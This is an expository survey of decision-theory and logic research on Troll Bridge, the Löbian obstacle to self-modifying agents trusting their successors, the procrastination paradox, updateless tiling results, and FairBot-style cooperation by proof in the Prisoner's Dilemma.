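Exploration causes problems of its own. *Musings on Exploration* (2018), by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, points out that an agent should never launch a nuclear arsenal just to see what happens. Diffractor proposes that agents experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. *Predictable Exploration* adds that random trials show only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict and copy the agent, the opponent fails to anticipate random defections, so they score well and the agent learns to defect. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration a hack, arguing that an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already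 uncertain enough about what it will do.

### Agents that weigh probabilities

The agent that needs a proof would not cross anyway, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Demski therefore accepts the agent's choice and objects only to its certainty that the bridge would collapse. An agent that weighs risks should do better. If it is 99% sure that the bridge will hold, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 on average, compared with 0 for staying.

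Consider an agent that applies three rules in order:

1. If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
2. If the probability of staying is zero, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking it. If there is a tie, stay.

The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses under rule 1. We assume that the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves, probability 0 to whatever PA refutes, and a positive probability to everything else.

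Suppose PA proves E and the agent crosses. Because E has probability 1, the expected payoff of crossing is −10 wherever it is defined, which is worse than 0. So the agent must have crossed under rule 1 rather than rule 3, and the troll destroys the bridge. Once again PA proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. The agent is now certain that crossing brings −10, so it stays.

This time the choice itself looks wrong. If PA is sound, rule 1 never applies, and an agent that crossed because of its expected payoff would get 10. The agent would stay even if the collapse meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it treats the collapse as certain if it crosses, rather than weighing a small risk of collapse against a large gain.

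For an agent that explores, the troll also destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random to explore. The agent plays many rounds, and its probabilities must respect the proofs it has found. Suppose it has proved that crossing is bad in a given round but crosses anyway. It didn't cross for the expected payoff, so it was either exploring or following rule 1, and the bridge collapses in both cases. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing is bad. From then on, it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge collapses every time, so its experience seems to confirm that crossing is bad.

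A reader objected that a real agent doesn't know every theorem of PA and might cross because it hasn't found the proof of E. Demski replied that the argument requires only proofs that the agent can find, and referred to Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A limited search is guaranteed to find the right proof only under further assumptions. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* credits Eisenstat with observing that Löb's theorem fails if □φ means "φ has probability at least 0.95" instead of "φ is provable". One reason is that a conclusion drawn from two such statements may have a probability of only 0.90.

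Logical inductors are a disputed case. Demski states without proof that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, then discover the Löbian proof and stop. Paul Christiano had doubted an earlier form of this claim in the discussion of Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth trades to make the agent cross.

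Diffractor followed this up in *passing troll bridge* (2018). In a standard logical inductor, a proof of E lets traders bet on E without limit at no risk, so the agent comes to believe E and doesn't cross. This supplies the step from □E to E. Diffractor's modified algorithm limits the size of each bet, so a rich trader who favors crossing can outweigh the traders who rely on the proof. The step from □E to E then fails, and the agent keeps crossing. Diffractor calls the solution "horribly hacky". The result depends on an unproved conjecture about a gambling game and on the assumption that news of collapses doesn't reach the market sooner than news of successful crossings.

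Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that there is no principled reason for the looser connection to logic. Tightening the connection would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions much worse.

### Is it reasonable to stay?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* rephrased the first agent's reasoning to sound sane. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Then I have proved that my system is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. So the bridge will collapse, and I shouldn't cross.

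Demski replied with the example of a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the player rejects the winning move. The reader answered that people who are unsure of their own skill can sensibly reason like this. Demski conceded the point but kept a narrower objection, that the reasoning is circular if the move looks bad only because the player expects mistakes to follow, and the player expects mistakes only because the move looks bad.

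Demski also allowed that the reasoning of the agent that needs a proof may be sane. Because that agent never takes a risk, it has an independent reason to think that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The agent that weighs probabilities lacks this reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk.

### Reasoning backward from the action

Eisenstat located the error in step 3 of the logical proof, which infers from the agent's crossing that its search for a proof succeeded. The search causes the crossing, so this step reasons from effect to cause. The inference is valid, but when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed, we want to hold fixed the facts that led to its choice. An agent that treated crossing as an intervention would hold the consistency of PA fixed and expect to get 10.

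Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In that puzzle, a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. The theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion.

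Intervention gets the agent across the bridge, but it leaves open which logical facts the agent should hold fixed. The same difficulty arises when several copies of an agent run at once. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that conditional expectations are hard to abandon. If an agent's expectations about what an action would bring differ from its expectations conditional on taking that action, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

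Demski proposes letting the agent learn its counterfactual expectations from experience. They must be correct for the actions it actually takes, but a proof alone does not have to change them. Suppose the agent has crossed many similar bridges and expects to get 10. If PA proved E, the agent would still expect 10 and would cross for that reason. The troll would leave the bridge alone, and E would be false. The argument from □E to E therefore fails, and Löb's theorem does not apply. The conditional expectation can then also be 10, so a bettor cannot exploit a difference between it and the counterfactual expectation.

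A reader worried about an agent that would disregard a proof that its expectations were wrong. Demski replied that any solution must accept something like this behavior, and that the agent would never encounter such a proof.

As of 2021, no theory made the two kinds of expectation agree in practice. Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty. The open box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. An agent that believes its choice cannot affect the contents takes only the closed box, as an experiment, and gets $10. It concludes that taking both would have got it $11. It never sees what would have happened if it had taken both, so it can hold this belief forever.

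The reader who worried about disregarding proofs had earlier suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski answered that the proof is short and an agent's early beliefs are unreliable, so the agent would have to stop before it had thought enough to judge anything well.

### Is the troll unfair?

In *Musings on Exploration*, Diffractor argues that Troll Bridge is not evidence against exploration, because a suitable troll can defeat almost any agent that learns. Randomized trials are one of the best ways to learn what causes what, and this troll punishes exactly those trials. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll struck whenever they thought of trying something unusual.

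Demski agrees about agents that do no logical reasoning. If such an agent starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing, so whether it fails depends on its initial beliefs. A harsher troll could punish any agent that crosses without a record of earlier successes, but then no agent could ever cross safely, and staying would be no mistake. The Löbian version is different because the agent fails whatever its initial beliefs, even though it would be safe if it crossed.

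The troll has to be tailored to the agent. One reader noticed that the logical proof fails if the agent crosses, instead of staying, when it finds no useful proof. Demski proposed a troll that also punishes crossing by default, but without having checked that proof in detail. The aim is to test one decision theory at a time, by a standard of bad reasoning that its own supporters would accept. Some supporters of proof-based agents reject the standard here. They think it makes sense for the agent to treat the consistency of PA as something it controls, and they call the problem unfair. Demski regards this as the crux for the logical version.

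Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. Giving up the chicken rule would remove the step that the proof relies on, but it would also bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common.

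## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot prove its equal trustworthy

In the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, Löb's theorem gives agents proofs that mislead them. When an agent builds other agents, the theorem instead rules out a proof that it needs. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, even an exact copy of itself.

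Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft paper from MIRI. They wanted a design that tiles, meaning that an agent with the design approves successors that share it, and those successors do the same, without limit. The term "tiling" comes from floor tiles, which repeat one pattern.

The successor may be more intelligent than its builder, in which case the builder cannot predict everything it will do. If the builder could, the builder would already be as smart. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning reliably about one's future versions even when they are far more intelligent. Similarly, we can be confident that a strong chess program will beat us without knowing any of its moves,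 because we know how it chooses them.

In MIRI's report on Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Soares use formal proof as their model of such abstract reasoning. They think it unlikely that real agents will base everything they do on proofs, but they know of no better formal model, and they argue that the usual expected utility framework does not respect the Vingean principle.

### From "the child proved it" to "it is true"

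Let T be the parent's proof system, which contains PA, and let G be a sentence that describes the parent's goal. The parent takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to build a child that follows the same rule with a proof system T′. We write D(c) for "the child takes action c" and □′ for provability in T′. From the child's source code, the parent can prove for every possible action c that the child takes c only if it has the right proof:

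(1) D(c) → □′(D(c) → G)

To justify building the child, the parent needs to prove for every c that

(2) D(c) → G

The step from (1) to (2) requires

(3) □′(D(c) → G) → (D(c) → G)

With (3), the argument is short. If the child takes c, then T′ proves D(c) → G, so D(c) → G is true, and since the child does take c, G follows. (A further condition covers a child that finds no proof and does nothing, which the parent must show to be harmless.)

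The sentences in (3) belong to the soundness schema for T′. Suppose the child uses the same system as the parent, so T′ = T. By Löb's theorem, T proves (3) for a given c only if T proves D(c) → G. The parent would therefore need an independent proof, for every action open to the child, that the action leads to the goal or that the child will not take it. To find these proofs, it would have to work through the child's decisions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

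The parent could check the child's proof instead if it had the proof in front of it, because the system T, like PA, proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ" for each particular number n. But the parent has to decide whether to build the child before the child has found any proofs, so it needs the general statement about all of them.

The same obstacle arises for agents that compare options. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes an agent with a default policy, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component may suggest a different action, which the agent takes only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. This design resembles the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the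 change is worthwhile.

To approve a successor of this kind that uses the same proof system, the agent must assume that whenever the successor proves an action to be at least as good as its default, the action really is. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst policy. The same obstacle applies to an agent that leaves its code alone, because in this model it is also choosing a successor and cannot use the argument above to justify that choice.

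A related result in epistemology concerns idealized machines that know arithmetic and can reflect on their own knowledge. According to *Self-referential theories* (2020), such a machine cannot know both its own code and that everything it knows is true. But the logician Timothy Carlson proved that it can know that everything it knows is true and that it has some code, as long as it does not know which code. This is little help to an agent that has to read its source code to improve it.

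### Trust that runs out

A parent can approve a child with a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ, in a form that also covers formulas about an arbitrary number x. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever T₆ proves is true, so it can build a child that uses T₆. That child can build one that uses T₅. As Fallenstein and Soares note, the agent can rewrite itself seven times, and the last descendant, which uses T₀, cannot approve a child.

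Starting at a higher stage only postpones the end. Logicians can extend the tower past all the finite stages to T_ω, which combines every Tₙ, and then beyond it. An agent at stage ω can choose a child at any finite stage, but each later child must be at a lower stage than its parent. Starting beyond ω doesn't avoid the problem, because the stages are numbered by ordinals and every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

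Each generation also loses mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows more and more branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA also proves that each height has a proof in PA. T₁ contains the soundness schema for PA, so it can conclude that the player always wins. A parent that uses T₁ can therefore solve a problem that its child, which uses T₀, cannot.

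### An endless chain that collapses

If a system can prove the soundness only of systems below it in the tower, a natural idea is to build a tower with no bottom. For every n, let Tₙ be PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Then T₀ proves T₁ sound, T₁ proves T₂ sound, and so on. No system has an axiom about its own soundness, and all of them look equally strong.

The definition is circular, since the axioms of T₀ mention T₁, whose axioms mention T₂. But Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies it. These theories are, however, inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "every system in the chain is inconsistent".

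1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves X, and in particular proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. One of the axioms of Tₙ is "if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So Tₙ proves 0 = 1.
4. This holds for every n, so X is true.

PA can carry out this argument, so PA ⊢ □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Since PA is sound, every system in the chain is inconsistent. The argument uses only the consistency instance of each soundness schema, so the systems would still be inconsistent if each proved only the consistency of the next, not its soundness.

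Another attempted repair changes the test for actions instead of the axioms, but it fails because the new test permits every action. Suppose the agent may take an action if the action is safe, or if the agent can prove that the action passes this same test. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S with PA ⊢ S ↔ (the action is safe or □S). The test is meant to let a parent accept its child's proofs, with every chain of approvals ending in a proof of safety. But the equivalence gives □S → S, and Löb's theorem then gives S. Like Henkin's sentence, S is provable, whatever the action is.

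### Trust with a condition attached

Step 3 of the collapse relies on PA knowing that every system in the chain trusts the next one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present a chain in which this is true but PA cannot prove it. They attach a condition ψ(n) to the axioms, so that Tₙ is PA plus, for every φ,

ψ(n) → (Tₙ₊₁ proves φ → φ).

The condition ψ(n) must be provable for each number separately, but "ψ(n) holds for every n" must not be provable. One choice for ψ(n) is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", where ZFC is the standard axiom system for set theory and is much stronger than PA. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for each n by calculation, so each Tₙ can remove its own condition and prove Tₙ₊₁ sound. But "ψ(n) holds for every n" amounts to "ZFC is consistent", which PA does not prove.

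Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* proves the consistency of a close relative of this chain, and the same proof works here. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. PA refutes ψ(n) by calculation, so the extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect and Tₙ is just PA. Then Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus the soundness schema for PA, and so on up to T₀, so the theories form a finite tower of the harmless kind. Therefore, if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

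ZFC can prove that last sentence. Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. Then ZFC would prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent as long as ZFC is, and the same goes for every system further down.

This chain escapes the Löbian obstacle. A parent can prove its child sound, the child can do the same for its own child, and so on without end. However, every system in the chain proves that ZFC is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add "ZFC is consistent" to all of them as an axiom. All the conditions then hold at once, and PA can show that each enlarged system proves the next one consistent. Systems in such a chain are inconsistent, so each original Tₙ must refute the added axiom.

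An agent with these beliefs expects a search through all ZFC proofs to find a contradiction eventually. In effect, it believes the chain of trust ends at some number, but that number exists only in nonstandard models, so no real generation will ever reach it.

In Fallenstein's own chain, from work with Paul Christiano, each system proves that the next is consistent but does not prove the full soundness schema for it. This weaker requirement avoids false theorems. Each Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, all of these systems are sound.

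Knowing that its child's system is consistent is enough for a parent to believe any sentence the child proves of the form "every number x passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test. If such a sentence is false, some number fails, and PA can prove that by calculation, so any system that contains PA and proves the sentence is inconsistent. One of Fallenstein's examples is the goal "do not destroy the world", provided a computer could check whether the world still exists at any given time.

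Each system still proves slightly more than the next. But the systems' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of strength, stop decreasing after finitely many generations, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that collect rewards forever, with later rewards given less weight. They compare two infinite totals through their finite parts. One plan is at least as good as another if, for any two cutoff times, the first plan's reward up to one cutoff, plus the most that could follow, is at least the second plan's reward up to the other cutoff. When a computer can calculate the rewards and weights, this condition has the required form. Many goals don't have that form. For example, "Someone will eventually cure this disease" is true if a cure is found at any future time, and a consistent system can prove such a sentence even if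 it is false.

### A constant that drops by one

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets parent and child use literally the same system. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works for any value of some parameter. Here the parameter is a new constant κ (kappa). It stands for a natural number, but the axioms do not settle which one. The system T_κ consists of PA plus, for every formula φ,

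κ > 0 → (T_κ proves φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

Whatever a child proves about κ, its parent may conclude about κ − 1, if κ is greater than zero.

The system is consistent because κ can have any value. When κ = 0, the new axioms are vacuously true, so the ordinary natural numbers are a model of T_κ. If they are a model when κ = n, then everything T_κ proves is true for that value, so φ(n) is true whenever T_κ proves φ(κ). When κ = n + 1, φ(n) is φ(κ − 1), so the new axioms hold again. By induction, the ordinary natural numbers are a model of T_κ for every value of κ.

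Suppose each agent's goal is to keep the world safe for the next κ steps. At time 1, the child will act only if it can prove that the world stays safe from time 1 to time 1 + κ. At time 0, the parent may conclude only that the world stays safe from time 1 to time κ. This is enough, because the parent's own goal ends at time κ and it can check time 0 itself. If κ = 0, only the present step matters and the parent need not rely on the child. The child can approve its own child by the same reasoning, with no loss of strength.

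From outside, we know that the proof is valid for every value of κ, so if T_κ proves that the world is safe for κ steps, the world is safe forever. The agent cannot draw this conclusion. It acts as though the world might stop mattering after some unknown number of steps, and it is hard to say what value of κ a reasonable agent would assume. The programmer must also express the goal step by step, so again the method does not suit a goal with no deadline.

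### The agent that leaves it to its successor

The procrastination paradox explains why these repairs have trouble with open-ended goals. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait until the next step, when it will face the same choice. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that a later version of itself will. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will be pressed even if it waits, and it sees no harm in waiting. Every later version reasons in the same way, so the button is never pressed.

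*Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives a similar example, in which a mathematician is sure of a theorem because her proof relies on her advisor's proof, which relies on the advisor's advisor's proof, and so on without end. Infinitely many people have proved the theorem, each in a slightly different way, but none of them has given a reason to believe it.

Behind the paradox is a theorem about infinite chains of proof systems. If a program can list the systems in the chain, and each of them proves the next one sound, then none of them is sound. All their models are nonstandard. The proof follows the story closely. Let agent n use the system Tₙ, and let Eₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves Eₙ. (Quining makes this definition possible, and each agent has unlimited time to search for a proof.)

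1. Tₙ can reason that agent n + 1 either presses the button or does not.
2. If it does, Eₙ is true.
3. If it does not, Tₙ₊₁ proves Eₙ₊₁. Since Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ sound, it concludes that Eₙ₊₁ is true. Then some agent after agent n + 1 presses the button, so Eₙ is true here too.
4. So Tₙ proves Eₙ, for every n.
5. Therefore no agent presses the button, and every Eₙ is false.

The guarded chain of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff is one of these chains. Its agents leave the button for their successors to press, confident that one of them will. In the nonstandard models of their beliefs, a successor does press it, but only at a time later than any finite number of steps.

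Logicians have studied such chains for their own sake. According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Roughly, a theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that every y passes this test". Eₙ has this form because it states that there is a later agent for which no proof works. Fallenstein's chain shows that trust in sentences about every number can continue down an endless chain of true theories, but the 2-consistency result rules this out for sentences like Eₙ.

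The paradox arises when an agent knows of no last step and considers waiting as good as acting. If every agent knows that there will be only a hundred steps, the last one has no successor to rely on and must press the button itself, so its predecessors can wait without harm. A preference for pressing the button sooner also helps, because it makes waiting worse than acting.

An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button immediately, because it cannot prove that its successor's proofs are correct and so cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good repair must not bring the paradox back. Parametric polymorphism does not bring it back. If the goal is for someone to press the button within κ steps, the agent has to allow for κ = 0, which leaves no time for a successor, so it presses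 the button now.

### Replacing proof with expected utility

These repairs show that an agent can have a successor as strong as itself, but nobody would choose to build an agent that thinks set theory is inconsistent or that the future might end after κ steps. Later work considered agents that reason with probabilities. In *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Condition D2 fails because a conclusion can be less likely than either of its premises, as in the discussion of Troll Bridge.

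This removes an argument against self-trust but doesn't provide one for it. It also doesn't prevent procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, allows almost the same paradox.

Armstrong did not prove tiling for any probabilistic agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some such results. It defines trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a human and an AI. The definition also covers an AI that is content to let people shut it down.

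Many agents fail to tile for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent that decides based on what it has seen will refuse to pay after heads, because paying can then only lose it money. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average, so the agent would like to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays anyway, because it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. This is why Demski and colleagues study UDT.

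An agent's policy can be described as a table with one action for each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force particular entries of the table. Each self-modification is paired with a harmless action that looks the same from outside. For example, an agent that could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron could also just pretend to rewire them.

The easiest result concerns UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory that chooses its whole policy at once. The result assumes a fair world, where the agent's payoff depends on what it does and not on how it comes to do it. For any policy that uses self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behavior without it and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one decision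 and has no later decisions to trust.

UDT 1.0 chooses each entry separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, which fits the Vingean principle better. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it presses red and can miss the $10, so it would have reason to rewrite itself.

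One way to exclude these cases is to assume that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. Together with fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" about the agent's faith in its own decisions. The assumption doesn't explain where that faith comes from.

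Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion by having the agent reason about its decision procedure. It needs five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modification forces exactly one entry of the table, which cannot be the entry it belongs to, and it cannot force another self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** A self-modification is worth exactly as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to make the forced choice anyway.
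- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that its choices follow the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know what they will be.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the choice that looks best by itself at another point is also part of the best combination with its present action.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** "Argmax" means whichever option has the highest expected utility. The agent must expect that if its other choice is whatever comes out best, the result will be at least as good as the best specific combination it can evaluate now.

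The proof shows that some ordinary action now is at least as good as the agent modifying itself to make choice c later. By fine-grained fairness, the self-modification is worth the same as pretending to self-modify and then making choice c anyway, which cannot be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any choice later. Faith in joint argmax lets the agent replace the specific later choice with "whatever comes out best" without losing expected utility. By action coordination, its later self would pick this choice on its own, and by knowledge of the decision procedure, it will in fact do so.

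This agent must assume that whatever its later self judges best will be at least as good as the best option it can find now. This replaces the proof-based parent's assumption that whatever the child proved is true. No counterpart of Löb's theorem is known to rule out the new assumption, but the agent does not derive it from anything more basic. The tiling theorem shows that this kind of self-trust is enough for tiling, but not how an agent could come to have it.

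Demski and colleagues consider the assumption too strong. It requires the agent to know exactly how good its later self's choice will be, or to overestimate it, though the agent need not know which choice that will be. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumptions also involve the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which bring back problems of self-reference in another form. The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax these limits, but some restriction will probably remain for agents that learn, since such an agent can never observe all the consequences of changing itself permanently.

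### Settling for approximate trust

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong by up to ε about how good its later choice will be. The original proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, and its other steps are exact, so no self-modification can look better than every ordinary action by more than ε. For this to become full trust, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns. It also has to shrink for all the choices that a self-modification could force, since otherwise the agent might always find one later decision that it still wants to control.

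Real agents are also uncertain about the results of calculations they have not finished. Demski and colleagues would like to combine UDT with logical induction, whose probabilities have some self-trust built in. So far the two do not combine well, because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary, since it has done little computation by then. In an earlier attempt, Martín Soto and Demski developed a version of UDT that they do not consider very good, and they did not obtain a tiling theorem. The 2025 paper offers conjectures about the further conditions such an agent would have to meet.

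In the discussion of *seeking collaborators*, Demski's invitation to join this research, a reader suggests avoiding the problem by assuming that one part of the learning algorithm, the "meta level", never changes while the AI it trains becomes very capable. It might then be easier to show that the AI ends up with desirable properties. The reader still thinks the Löbian obstacle would matter for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, because such an AI could eventually revise the meta level too.

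*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the obstacle as a proof that no consistent system can fully certify a successor with the same structure, and its proposal for self-improving systems requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the older research as a search for agents that can reason about their successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". A limited period reduces both dangers because the agent has a last step at which someone must press the button, and it needs no guarantee about later steps. When the period ends, however, the agent has to decide again whether to trust its modified self.

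## FairBot and PrudentBot: cooperation by proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving that a successor as strong as itself is trustworthy. In a game between two agents, the same theorem can give each agent the proof it needs to trust the other.

The game is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect. The prediction can change when the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing.

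### Cooperating only with exact copies

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the case for cooperation to the 1960s, when Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. J. V. Howard later spelled out the reasoning: two rational players in the same situation will make the same choice, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality", but it is controversial whether similarity alone justifies cooperating.

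Programs that can read each other's code can base their moves on it. In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and Howard independently described a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. CliqueBot uses quining to obtain its own code for the comparison. Two copies cooperate with each other, and CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

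Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the program in 2004 and analyzed it as part of a larger game, in which each player's move is to submit a program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because a player who switched to a different program would face defection and get at most 1 instead of 2. However, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that every equilibrium of the original game in which the players don't randomize carries over to the larger game. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's source code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

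CliqueBot is also very brittle. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee's was a formula in the language of recursion theory. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues write in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two programs would have defected against each other. Even adding a comment to the code ends cooperation. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but the list would cover only programs the programmer had foreseen. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is more flexible, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

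### Two FairBots

FairBot replaces the comparison of code with a search for a proof.

```
FairBot, given the code of an opponent X:
    if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot", cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

As before, we give the agent a halting oracle, so it always learns whether a proof exists. An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it.

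The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays another FairBot. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes each as seemingly waiting for a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code, just as both answers seemed to fit Henkin's sentence.

Suppose two programmers have independently written FairBots, perhaps in different languages. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

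1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot cooperates, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. Suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A, and it proves B.
3. By step 1, B and A are both true.
4. So if PA proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.

PA can prove all of this from the two programs' code, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Critch showed that it also holds for FairBots with a limited proof search, if the limit is large enough.

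Two FairBots are in equilibrium, but for a different reason than two CliqueBots. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 1, because FairBot is unexploitable, and a player who switches to another program that cooperates gets at most 2.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as both systems contain PA. A PA proof of "A and B" is then a proof in each system, so the earlier argument still works. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two programs cooperate even though their systems contradict each other. However, the second FairBot can be exploited. If its opponent cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise, this FairBot proves that the opponent will cooperate, and so it cooperates, but the opponent always defects because PA is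 consistent.

### The mirror image of FairBot

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code gives CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". It defects if PA proves that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot might look like the friendlier program because it cooperates by default. Let A be the statement that the first CupodBot defects, and B the statement that the second defects. If PA proves A, the second defects, and if PA proves B, the first defects. These are the same two conditionals as before, so Löb's theorem again gives a proof of A ∧ B.

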